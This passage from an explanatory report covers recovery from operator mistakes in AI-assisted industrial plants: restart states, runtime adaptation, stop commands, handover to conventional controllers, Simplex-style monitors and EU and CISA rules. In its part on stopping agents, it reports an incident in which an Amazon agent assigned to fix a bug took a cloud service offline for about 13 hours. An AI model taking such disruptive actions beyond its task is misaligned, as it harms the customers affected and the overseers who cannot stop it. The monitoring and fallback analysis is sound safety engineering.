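or about one in four. In practice the order matters more than the average. If the only weld comes at the end, the robot can reverse everything up to that point, but if it comes at the start, every later attempt has to keep it.

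### Why trying again does not correct a wrong instruction

Retrying works because small physical variations can make the same movement fail once and succeed the next time. *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* gives the example of a robot that pushes a peg slowly into a hole and stops if the force gets too high. If the peg has not gone in far enough, the robot pulls back, shifts slightly in a random direction and tries again. After three failed tries, it reports an error. The researchers had tested this only in simulation when they wrote the paper.

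If each try succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each try succeeds independently with probability *q* = 0.6, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is about 94%. But if the operator told the agent to use a peg that is too large for the hole, *q* is 0 and further tries will also fail. Lanese and colleagues use a monitoring rule to detect when an assembly might be stuck in a loop of failed tries.

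If an operator names the wrong hole and the peg fits, the robot may insert it on the first try without raising an error. Someone then has to notice the mistake and ask for undo. Reverse execution can still remove the peg without anyone writing a new program. The operator has to correct the instruction before the robot goes forward again, or it will put the peg back into the same hole.

### When the control program and the machine fall out of step

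Reverse execution depends on the software having an accurate record of which step the robot has reached, and after a stoppage it may not have one. Suppose a station clamps a door panel, applies glue and presses a trim strip onto the panel. While robot 2 is pressing, the operator means to send robot 3 home but tells the agent to send robot 2. If no interlock blocks the command, robot 2 withdraws and leaves the strip half attached. The control program still lists pressing as under way and waits for a signal that the robot will never send. Restoring an old setpoint cannot undo the error, because no setpoint has changed.

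*Calculating Restart States for Systems Modeled by Operations Using Supervisory Control Theory* (Bergagård and Fabian, 2013) explains how this mismatch arises in general. A control program divides production into operations, each of which has not started, is running or is complete. Normally the program and the machine advance together. An error leaves the machine in a physical state that does not match the program's record, and the repair can increase the mismatch, for example if a technician moves a robot out of the way to reach a broken part. If someone then presses start, the program may send a command meant for a machine in a different position.

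A *restart state* is a point in the control sequence from which production can correctly resume. *Restarting manufacturing systems; restart states and restartability* (Andersson, Lennartson and Fabian, 2010) introduces a restart method that also works after unforeseen errors. While the plant is running, the method needs no more computing power than a standard PLC provides. The paper also gives conditions that guarantee a restart wherever an error occurs, and indicates how engineers could rebuild a system that does not allow this.

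Bergagård and Fabian calculate the restart states before production begins. The states depend on what the program was doing when it stopped, whatever the cause, so in principle they should work as well after a mistaken command as after a broken gripper, though this research concerned faults in the equipment and the product.

### Calculating restart states for a gluing station

The calculation starts from a list of operations and rules about their order. For each operation that could be running when an error occurs, software lists every state that can result from marking that operation, and any others that have started, as "not started". It then discards the states that break a rule or from which production could never finish.

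At the gluing station, the panel has to be in the clamp before the robot applies glue, and the glue has to be on before the robot presses. Another rule forbids gluing the same panel twice. If an error interrupts pressing, there are four candidates:

| Operations to mark as "not started" | Clamp | Glue | Press | Is it a restart state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Complete | Complete | Not started | Yes |
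| Press and glue | Complete | Not started | Not started | No, the robot would apply glue twice |
| Press and clamp | Not started | Complete | Not started | No, gluing cannot come before clamping |
| All three | Not started | Not started | Not started | No, the robot would apply glue twice |

If the error interrupts gluing instead, there is no restart state, because both ways back would repeat the gluing. The operator has to remove the panel and start with a new one.

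This is useful to learn while engineers are still designing the station. If workers can wipe a panel clean, the engineers could replace the ban on repeated gluing with a rule that workers must clean the panel first. Bergagård and Fabian give a similar example, a vessel that must be cleaned before it is refilled.

The number of candidates grows quickly. With *n* operations there can be up to

*n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹

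combinations of an interrupted operation and others to mark as "not started". That is 12 for three operations, 448 for seven and more than 10 million for 20. In Bergagård and Fabian's own example, with seven operations and three machines, 90 of the 448 combinations satisfied the rules about order, some of them only at certain moments. For larger systems, they point to algorithms that avoid listing every state separately.

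Engineers can also change normal production to keep a good restart state available. In the example with seven operations, one operation could not be repeated once either of two others had started. Making those two wait until another operation had finished kept the preferred restart state available while that operation ran. This made production less flexible, since the factory could no longer run some of the operations in parallel.

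### What the operator has to do

With the restart states already calculated, the operator has four steps to carry out:

1. Choose a restart state from the list for the interrupted operation.
2. Set the control program to that state.
3. Put the machine and the product into a matching physical state, with the help of instructions.
4. Start production.

After the mistaken order to robot 2, the operator would set the program to "clamped, glued, not pressed". They would then remove the half-attached strip, check that the panel is still in the clamp and the glue is intact, and make sure the robot is in its starting position. Without these physical steps, the robot would press a second strip onto the first. The program also has to be changed, because otherwise it would keep waiting for the end of a pressing operation that nobody has restarted.

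Some restart states are much easier to reach than others. Bergagård and Fabian show how to identify those that involve only the machines used in the interrupted operation, and those in which every affected machine is in its home position. An operator can usually send a robot home easily, but placing it halfway through a movement takes skill.

Instructions can also come through augmented-reality glasses. University West reports that operators at a factory in Brastad, Sweden, have tested such glasses, with an AI avatar, for resolving production stops. The project's manager thinks the prototype could suit newly hired operators.

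A restart state also leaves out much physical detail. In Bergagård and Fabian's model, the physical state includes where the products are and which machines are idle, but not, for example, the age of a machine. At the gluing station, a panel would count as "glued" whether the robot applied the glue two minutes or two hours ago. If the glue dries in 20 minutes and the repair takes 40, the operator can follow all four steps and still produce a panel whose trim falls off. To prevent this, engineers would have to add a time limit to that restart state.

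Restart states are also specific to one control program. If an agent has added or reordered operations, someone has to recalculate the restart states before relying on them.

### The windscreen station

Bergagård, Falkman and Fabian (2015), in *Modeling and automatic calculation of restart states for an industrial windscreen mounting*, applied the method to an existing station that mounts windscreens on car bodies. Engineers commonly extend the control program with a separate solution for each error they foresee, which takes a lot of time and can still miss relevant errors. With the new method, they describe normal production and what may or may not happen after a restart, and software calculates the restart states for every state of the control program.

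In the doctoral thesis *On restart of automated manufacturing systems* (2015), Bergagård concluded that the model was adequate for the station and that the method would have improved restarts after past stoppages. This retrospective judgment supports using the method at a real station, but it does not measure how much faster operators restart production with it. Bergagård also implemented the method in a laboratory manufacturing system, where it allowed restarts after unforeseen errors.

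### Going forward to another acceptable state

Sometimes there is no way back, but there is a good way on. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 liters of liquid with 10 kg of dye. The operator wants 2% more dye, or 10.2 kg, but says "twenty percent", and the agent brings the total to 12 kg. Nobody can take the extra dye out. But the customer cares about the concentration, which should be 10.2 grams per liter, and 12 kg of dye gives that concentration in

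12,000 / 10.2 ≈ 1,176 liters

The operator can therefore add about 176 liters of water and get a larger batch of the right color. If the tank holds only 1,100 liters, the operator has to drain about 65 liters first. Either way, the product is fine, even though the tank was never in this state before.

Attard and colleagues compare reversal with this kind of corrective action, which they call *runtime adaptation*. Software monitors whether a stated requirement still holds, such as "robots never block when entering a docking station", and if it does not, applies a remedy that engineers prepared in advance. Reversal guarantees a return to an earlier state or an equivalent one, while adaptation only aims for a state that meets the requirement.

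They apply both approaches to a hypothetical chip factory, where mobile robots with arms carry trays between machines and storage units:

| Problem | Reversal | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the dock where a robot should deliver a tray | The robot takes the tray back along the same route | The robot takes the tray back or delivers it to a second storage unit |
| Strong vibration suggests that the chips on a tray are damaged | The robot throws the chips away and fetches new ones | The same |
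| A collision damages a robot's arm | Not possible | The robot goes to the repair bay and another takes over its work |
| The air contains too much dust | Filters clean the air and the robots clean their wheels | The same |

At the blocked dock, the robot can simply reverse its route by visiting the same waypoints in the opposite order. But this returns the tray to a machine that has already finished with it, which could hold up the next tray. Sending the tray to a second storage unit keeps production moving, if there is one and it has room.

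The two approaches lead to the same commands for the damaged chips. A test could show whether the chips still work, but throwing them away is often cheaper. The factory can do this only while it has replacements in stock, so a robot that shakes every tray would eventually use up the supply.

The advantage of adaptation is clearest with the damaged arm. No sequence of robot movements can repair the arm, but the factory can carry on without it. This remedy works only if the robot can still drive safely to the repair bay. Where a mechanical fault makes that doubtful, Attard and colleagues suggest that the robot may have to be switched off.

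Production creates the dust, so returning the robots to their starting positions would not remove it. In the example, a sensor measures 5,001 particles per cubic meter, above the limit of 3,520. The software runs the filters, a second time if necessary, and sends the robots to clean their wheels. This can be called an indirect reversal, because the air returns to its earlier quality, or an adaptation, because the robots do something new.

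Attard and colleagues based their comparison on example scenarios, which they did not run in a factory. The comparison suggests that the choice of approach matters mainly when exact reversal is impossible or when another destination is better than the old one. The approaches also work well together. For example, a robot on its way to the repair bay can use reversible movements so that it can back out if something blocks the bay.

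Monitoring may not detect a user error. If an operator sends a tray to storage unit 2 instead of unit 1, the dock is free, the chips are intact and the air is clean, so no requirement fails and no remedy starts. Once someone notices, a robot could return the tray to where it came from, carry it directly to unit 1, or leave it in unit 2 while a planner changes the next pickup. Leaving it takes the least work, but only someone who knows the production plan can tell whether that is acceptable.

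### Agents that look for a way out of a faulty state

Prepared remedies cover only the problems someone anticipated. Vyas and colleagues instead had language-model agents work out a remedy for each equipment fault, using a database that links the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. The agents propose, simulate and revise plans, as in the system Vyas and Mercangöz built, but an added planning agent uses a map of the plant's states and permitted moves to choose a path from the faulty state to a working one. The action agent then turns the path into commands or new setpoints for the simulation to test. If no plan passes in time, a safety system takes over.

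Both test plants were simulations. The mixing rig copies laboratory equipment with four tanks, a main pump, a bypass pump and valves that are either open or closed. It fills three tanks and empties them into the fourth, and the agents choose which pumps to run and which valves to open. In the reactor, three conventional controllers hold the temperature, the liquid level and the inflow, and the agents choose new setpoints for them.

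Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two small models from OpenAI:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1 mini: successes | Average time | GPT-4o mini: successes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing rig: failed pump | 10 | 36 s | 10 | 39 s |
| Mixing rig: weakened pump | 10 | 34 s | 5 | 33 s |
| Mixing rig: clogging | 10 | 34 s | 10 | 51 s |
| Mixing rig: faulty sensor | 10 | 31 s | 6 | 42 s |
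| Mixing rig: leak | 10 | 32 s | 10 | 45 s |
| Reactor: deposits that reduce cooling | 8 | 51 s | 9 | 43 s |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 51 s | 10 | 37 s |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost shut | 10 | 54 s | 4 | 51 s |

Across the faults, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 50 runs on the mixing rig and 28 of 30 on the reactor. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 41 of 50 and 23 of 30. The paper's totals for the mixing rig, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, include ten more runs per model, probably the trials without a fault.

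A single call to a model took about two to three seconds. On the mixing rig, most of the remaining time went on retrieving plant data, simulating the result and repeating the process for each step of the production sequence.

On the mixing rig, GPT-4o mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it sometimes added an unnecessary one. In the runs with the weakened pump, the planning agent chose a route around it, but the action agent switched the pump on anyway. Of the 184 devices the action agent switched on in those runs, 71 were unnecessary. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting it to devices allowed on the chosen path. In the runs with the faulty sensor, the planning agent often chose the bypass although the normal route still worked, and the action agent then carried out this wrong plan without error.

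With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1 mini always found acceptable setpoints, typically after about two corrections based on feedback. Feedback did not help GPT-4o mini, which failed in every run where its first proposal did not pass.

On the reactor, a run counted as a failure if the agents used up their five corrections and a simpler control program took over, even if the plant stayed in operation. The number of failures therefore does not measure how often the plant came to harm. A run could also count as a success despite lower output, as when the reactor's cooling system had deposits in it and the agents reduced the inflow.

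### When the agents have to give up

The safety system needs time to act as well, so the agents cannot use the whole recovery window. The latest moment for the handover is

*t*(handover) = *t*(irreversible) − *t*(fallback)

In the earlier example, the tank's contents spoil after 20 minutes and keep warming for four minutes after the heater is turned down, so the safety system has to take over by minute 16. If an alarm at 86 °C starts the agents after 12 minutes, they have four minutes, enough for about four runs of the length measured on the reactor. If the alarm comes only at 88 °C, after 16 minutes, the agents have no time to look for a plan and the safety system should act at once.

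The tests covered only equipment faults, so they provide little evidence of how well such agents would recover from a user's mistake. After such a mistake, an agent may treat the state the user set in error as normal operation, and the operator would have to give it the corrected goal before it could plan a recovery.

Building the plant database also takes considerable work, because companies often keep the necessary information in drawings and documents that software cannot read directly. Newer models would probably choose fewer wrong pumps, but they would still need that information.

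## Stopping the agent and handing back to conventional control

An operator who notices the tank heating toward 96 °C may want to stop the agent first and sort out the rest later. If the stop button only ends the agent's program, the tank will continue to heat, because the agent has already written the setpoint and the PLC keeps working toward the last one it received. Stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier actions and may not prevent the next one.

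### Commands that are still waiting

Suppose the agent has also told the plant's scheduler to start the transfer pump at 11:00. If the operator stops the agent at 10:10, the pump still starts at 11:00, because the scheduler runs the command without the agent. Other commands may be waiting in the agent's task list, in an approval queue or in a message still crossing the network. The stop command must reach all of these, as Gleb Tsipursky's Water Online guest column *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) states in its title.

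One way to meet this requirement is to number the agent's control sessions. Every command carries its session's number, and stopping the agent raises the number in the PLC, which then rejects any command with the old one. This resembles the counter that D'Agati and colleagues tested. It would also block the scheduler's command at 11:00, but it would not stop a sequence that the PLC has already started.

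Canceling all of the agent's pending commands when it is stopped can also be dangerous. Suppose the agent opens a feed valve that delivers 20 liters a minute and plans to close it after five minutes, once 100 liters have been added. If the operator stops the agent after two minutes and this also cancels the closing command, the valve stays open, and a tank with 300 liters of free space overflows 15 minutes after the valve opened. It is safer for the agent to send "add 100 liters" as a single command that the PLC completes by itself, including closing the valve. The operator can then choose between finishing the dose and closing the valve at once.

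How much an operator can still stop depends on how the plant has set up the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly reported incidents in which an AI agent failed the people who used or encountered it. It finds that what people could stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent completed before a person was next involved. In one case, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had no way to stop the agent because they had never dealt with it.

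The study found 12 types of failure, and all of them occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked alone. Closer supervision therefore changes the form failures take but does not rule them out. The incidents did not involve industrial plants, but agents there can also be supervised more or less closely. An agent that writes one setpoint at a time gives the operator more chances to step in than one that hands a whole sequence to a scheduler.

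### Four kinds of stop

"Stop" can mean at least four things to the person who says it:

| Kind of stop | What it does | What it means for the overheating tank |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Blocks the agent's commands and leaves the equipment running | The PLC keeps heating toward 96 °C |
| Holding the process | Brings the equipment to a prepared waiting condition | The PLC holds a safe temperature, the stirrer runs and the transfer pump stays off |
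| Controlled shutdown | Ends production in a planned order | The plant stops the feed, cools the contents and only then switches off the stirrer |
| Emergency stop | Stops dangerous equipment as fast as is safe | The heater and pumps stop, but the contents stay hot |

ISA-88, the main standard for batch control, makes similar distinctions. A *hold* runs a prepared routine that takes the equipment to a safe waiting condition, from which the batch can continue. A *stop* ends the batch in an orderly way, and an *abort* ends it quickly without the orderly steps. The contents keep reacting during a hold, so the routine may need a time limit. For example, an overnight hold will ruin a liquid that thickens after six hours at a high temperature.

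IEC 60204-1, the electrical safety standard for machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 immediately cuts power to the moving parts. Category 1 uses the power to bring them to a controlled stop, then cuts it. Category 2 also brings them to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, divides stops similarly. After a normal stop, the machine cuts the energy to the parts concerned. An operational stop leaves the energy on, but the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, and releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

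The regulation also requires an emergency stop to act "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". These two aims can conflict. If a robot holds a part by suction, cutting all power may drop the part, which the regulation forbids. In a reactor, cutting all power stops the stirrer and the cooling pump while the reaction keeps producing heat. If the contents are at 80 °C and warm by 2 °C a minute without cooling, they reach 90 °C in five minutes. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Where necessary, the stop must trigger or allow protective movements.

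Stopping one machine can also leave related equipment running. For machines that work together, the regulation requires the stop controls to also stop any related equipment that could be dangerous if left running. This would cover a conveyor that pushes parts into a stopped robot where someone is working. It might not cover a spray-coating machine whose pump keeps running after the arm stops, if the only result is a thick patch of coating.

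The emergency stop button needs its own path to the equipment, so that it works even if the agent, the network or the microphone fails. A spoken "stop" can't replace it. On the spray-coating machine, a spoken command would have to pass through two AI models first, which takes longer and could go wrong at either step.

### Handing the heater to an ordinary controller

Once the agent stops, the plant still needs something to control the temperature. Some agents set the heater's power directly, as in the laboratory test by Vyas and Mercangöz. A conventional controller then has to take over a heater that is already running, and a careless switchover can suddenly disturb the process.

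A common type of controller calculates its output *u* from two terms:

*u* = *Ke* + *I*

Here *e* is the error (the setpoint minus the measured temperature), *K* determines how strongly the controller reacts to *e*, and *I* is a running total of past errors. The controller needs *I* because a tank at the setpoint still loses heat, and *Ke* alone would then give no heating.

Suppose the setpoint is 80 °C, the tank is at 82 °C and the agent is running the heater at 40% of its power. With *K* = 5 percentage points per degree, *Ke* is −10. If *I* is still 70 from the last time the controller ran, the output will be 70 − 10 = 60%, so the heater's power would jump by 20 percentage points although the tank is already too hot.

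To avoid the jump, the software chooses *I* so that the first output equals the present one:

*I* = 40 − 5 × (−2) = 50

The controller starts at 40% and gradually reduces the heating because the error is negative. Engineers call this *bumpless transfer*. Many controllers do it automatically by tracking the actual output while something else controls the equipment.

When the agent writes only setpoints, the ordinary controller is already running the heater, so handing back mostly means giving it the right setpoint. This can also change the heater's output abruptly. With the tank at 84 °C, a setpoint of 96 °C and *I* = 30, the heater runs at 90%. Restoring the setpoint to 80 °C lowers the output to 10% in one step. A single electric heater can tolerate this, but if a boiler supplies steam to several tanks, the sudden drop in demand may disturb the other tanks. The software could instead lower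 the setpoint over a few minutes.

A smooth handover matters less when time is short. If the contents are close to spoiling, a controller that continues from 90% heating adds the heat that the handover was meant to prevent, so an abrupt change in heating is better.

A complete handover for the tank could go as follows:

1. Block the agent's commands and deal with those still waiting.
2. Read the temperature and the heater output from the equipment, not from the agent's last reply.
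3. Take the setpoint from the approved recipe, because the controller may still hold the mistaken 96 °C.
4. Match the new controller's output to the present one, unless the present one is dangerous.
5. Switch over, and check that the temperature responds.

The switch also has to block the agent's commands. Under the Machinery Regulation, the selected control mode overrides all others except the emergency stop. If an operator selects manual control, an agent that detects a falling temperature should not be able to set the temperature back to 96 °C.

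### Taking over while recovery is still possible

A handover can also come too late. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this with three components: a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers have verified thoroughly, and a monitor that switches between them. Even if the complex controller fails in a way nobody foresaw, the plant stays safe as long as the simple controller works and the monitor switches to it early enough. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which backs up its newer flight control software with simpler control laws based on those of the 747.

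"Early enough" has an exact meaning. Let *S* be the set of states within the plant's safety limits. The *recoverable region* *R* contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the plant within those limits:

*R* = {*x* : if the simple controller takes over at *x*, the plant stays in *S* from then on}

A state can be in *S* without being in *R*. In the earlier example, the tank's contents spoil at 90 °C and keep warming at nearly the same rate for four minutes after the controller turns down the heater. If *T* is their temperature and *r* the rate at which they are warming, in degrees per minute, they peak at about *T* + 4*r*. The tank is therefore recoverable if

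*T* + 4*r* < 90

The condition gives these results:

| Temperature now | Warming per minute | Peak after the takeover | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 °C | 0.5 °C | 88 °C | Yes |
| 88.5 °C | None | 88.5 °C | Yes |
| 86 °C | 1.2 °C | 90.8 °C | No |
| 89 °C | 0.5 °C | 91 °C | No |

All four tanks are below 90 °C at the takeover, but two will spoil. The third tank is cooler than the second but still cannot be saved, so an alarm based only on temperature would rank the tanks in the wrong order.

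The monitor has to act before the plant leaves the region, not afterward. Between two checks, the agent might turn the heater up as far as it goes. If the monitor checks every *d* minutes and the heater can warm the contents by at most *r*(max) degrees per minute, the agent may stay in control only while

*T* + (4 + *d*) × *r*(max) < 90

This gives the highest temperature at which the monitor can leave the agent in charge:

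| Fastest possible warming per minute | Check every minute | Check every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 87.5 °C | 85.5 °C |
| 1.2 °C | 84 °C | 79.2 °C |

With the stronger heater and a check every five minutes, the agent could not run an 80 °C recipe. The plant could check more often or limit the heating that the agent can order. A smooth handover also reduces the margin. If the simple controller reduces the stronger heater's output evenly over two minutes instead of at once, the contents heat up by another 1.2 °C, and the limit for checks every minute falls from 84 °C to 82.8 °C.

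Simplex switches to conventional control based on the state of the plant. The agents that Vyas and colleagues built to handle equipment faults hand over control when they run out of attempts or time. That rule is reasonable only if the plant remains recoverable until then.

The calculation also depends on an accurate model. If deposits or a different liquid keep the contents warming for six minutes after the takeover instead of four, a switch at 87.5 °C that seemed safe can let them reach 91 °C. A false sensor reading would mislead the monitor, as it misled the operators at Milford Haven. The simple controller also needs its own copy of the right setpoint, because if it reads the agent's 96 °C, it will heat the tank to that temperature.

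Even a perfect Simplex system would miss many user errors. If the tank's contents can safely be heated to 96 °C but the product comes out the wrong color at that temperature, the tank never approaches the edge of the safe region, so the monitor does not switch controllers.

### Fallback in working plants

The best-known industrial case is Google's data center cooling. In August 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that an AI system was controlling the cooling directly, under the supervision of data center operators. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the actions it predicted would save the most energy within the safety limits. It ran in the cloud, so its instructions had to reach the site before they took effect.

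The AI system discarded actions it was too uncertain about and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits. If the AI system violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer was designed to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the site's ordinary rules.

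Google reported average energy savings of around 30%, but not how often the fallback took over. The system was not a language model that followed spoken orders, so the case provides little evidence about recovering from a mistaken instruction. Its most useful feature for other plants is that the ordinary control system stayed in place and had final control over every command.

A newer example is a chemical plant in Japan, where the automation company Yokogawa and the materials maker JSR let an AI system control part of a distillation process for 35 days in early 2022. Conventional automatic control had not coped with that part, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted the AI system for regular use in 2023. Conventional automation would therefore be a poor fallback there, and the natural alternative is a human operator.

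CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Wang, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. An operator who last adjusted a valve by hand two years ago may not be able to take over effectively. Plants could have operators run the process by hand at regular intervals, when nothing is wrong.

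### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA wrote its guidance with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States. The voluntary guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

The guidance calls for failsafes that "revert to traditional automation or manual" control for any process that uses AI. Plants should also set thresholds at which they return to systems without AI, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. CISA also recommends contracts that let the operator switch off AI features, and logs that record the AI under its own identity. Those logs would make it easier to find the commands an agent left behind.

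In the guidance, the agencies advise plants to maintain a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behavior, so that they know when to restore from a backup. The guidance doesn't explain how to recover a half-finished batch. The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". By that standard, neither the simple controller nor the monitor in a Simplex system should contain a language model.

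### European law on stopping and reversing

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The word "reverse" comes closest to a right to undo, but it applies to the system's output. For the tank, the output is the setpoint of 96 °C, so an operator who overwrites it with 80 °C has arguably reversed it. The article does not mention the heated contents or expressly require the software to save the old value.

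The article doesn't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

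Many industrial agents will fall outside these rules. In critical infrastructure, they cover AI used as a *safety component* in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This list does not include a tank in a paint factory. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system is high-risk, but a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not, because the existing safety systems work independently of it.

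An agent that sets the lye dose at a water plant is harder to classify. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for automation, convenience or better performance where safety is not involved. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, as a wrong dose of lye could. Even then, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, the agent would count as high-risk infrastructure AI only if the utility using it has been designated a "critical entity".

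The main law for machines will be the Machinery Regulation. It will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers the spray-coating robot but generally not a heated tank without moving parts. The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the part of the AI Act where Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2, 2028. These will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine.

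The main rules compare like this:

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies | Stopping or overriding | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance by CISA and partners | AI in the control systems of critical infrastructure | Since December 2025, voluntary | Return to ordinary automation or manual control | Known good state and backups |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines placed on the EU market or put into service there | From January 20, 2027 | Normal and emergency stops, with limited exceptions for the latter | No duty in the rules on stopping |
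| AI Act, Article 14, for critical infrastructure | High-risk safety components | From December 2, 2027 | Override, reversal of the output and a halt in a safe state | No duty to restore the physical process |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machines | By August 2, 2028 | To reflect the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the final text |

The Machinery Regulation requires that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations", and saying "twenty" instead of "two" is surely foreseeable. But the rule is about danger, so a machine can still comply if the mistake ruins a batch of coated cables without putting anyone at risk.

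The regulation also requires that people can at all times correct machines whose behavior evolves on its own, again to keep the machines safe. It requires a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded to a machine, which must remain available for five years. That would be long enough to trace almost any latent fault, but the log's only purpose is to show the authorities that the machine complies. The manufacturer must be able to prove which version was installed, but the rule on the log does not require anyone to keep a copy that an engineer could reinstall.
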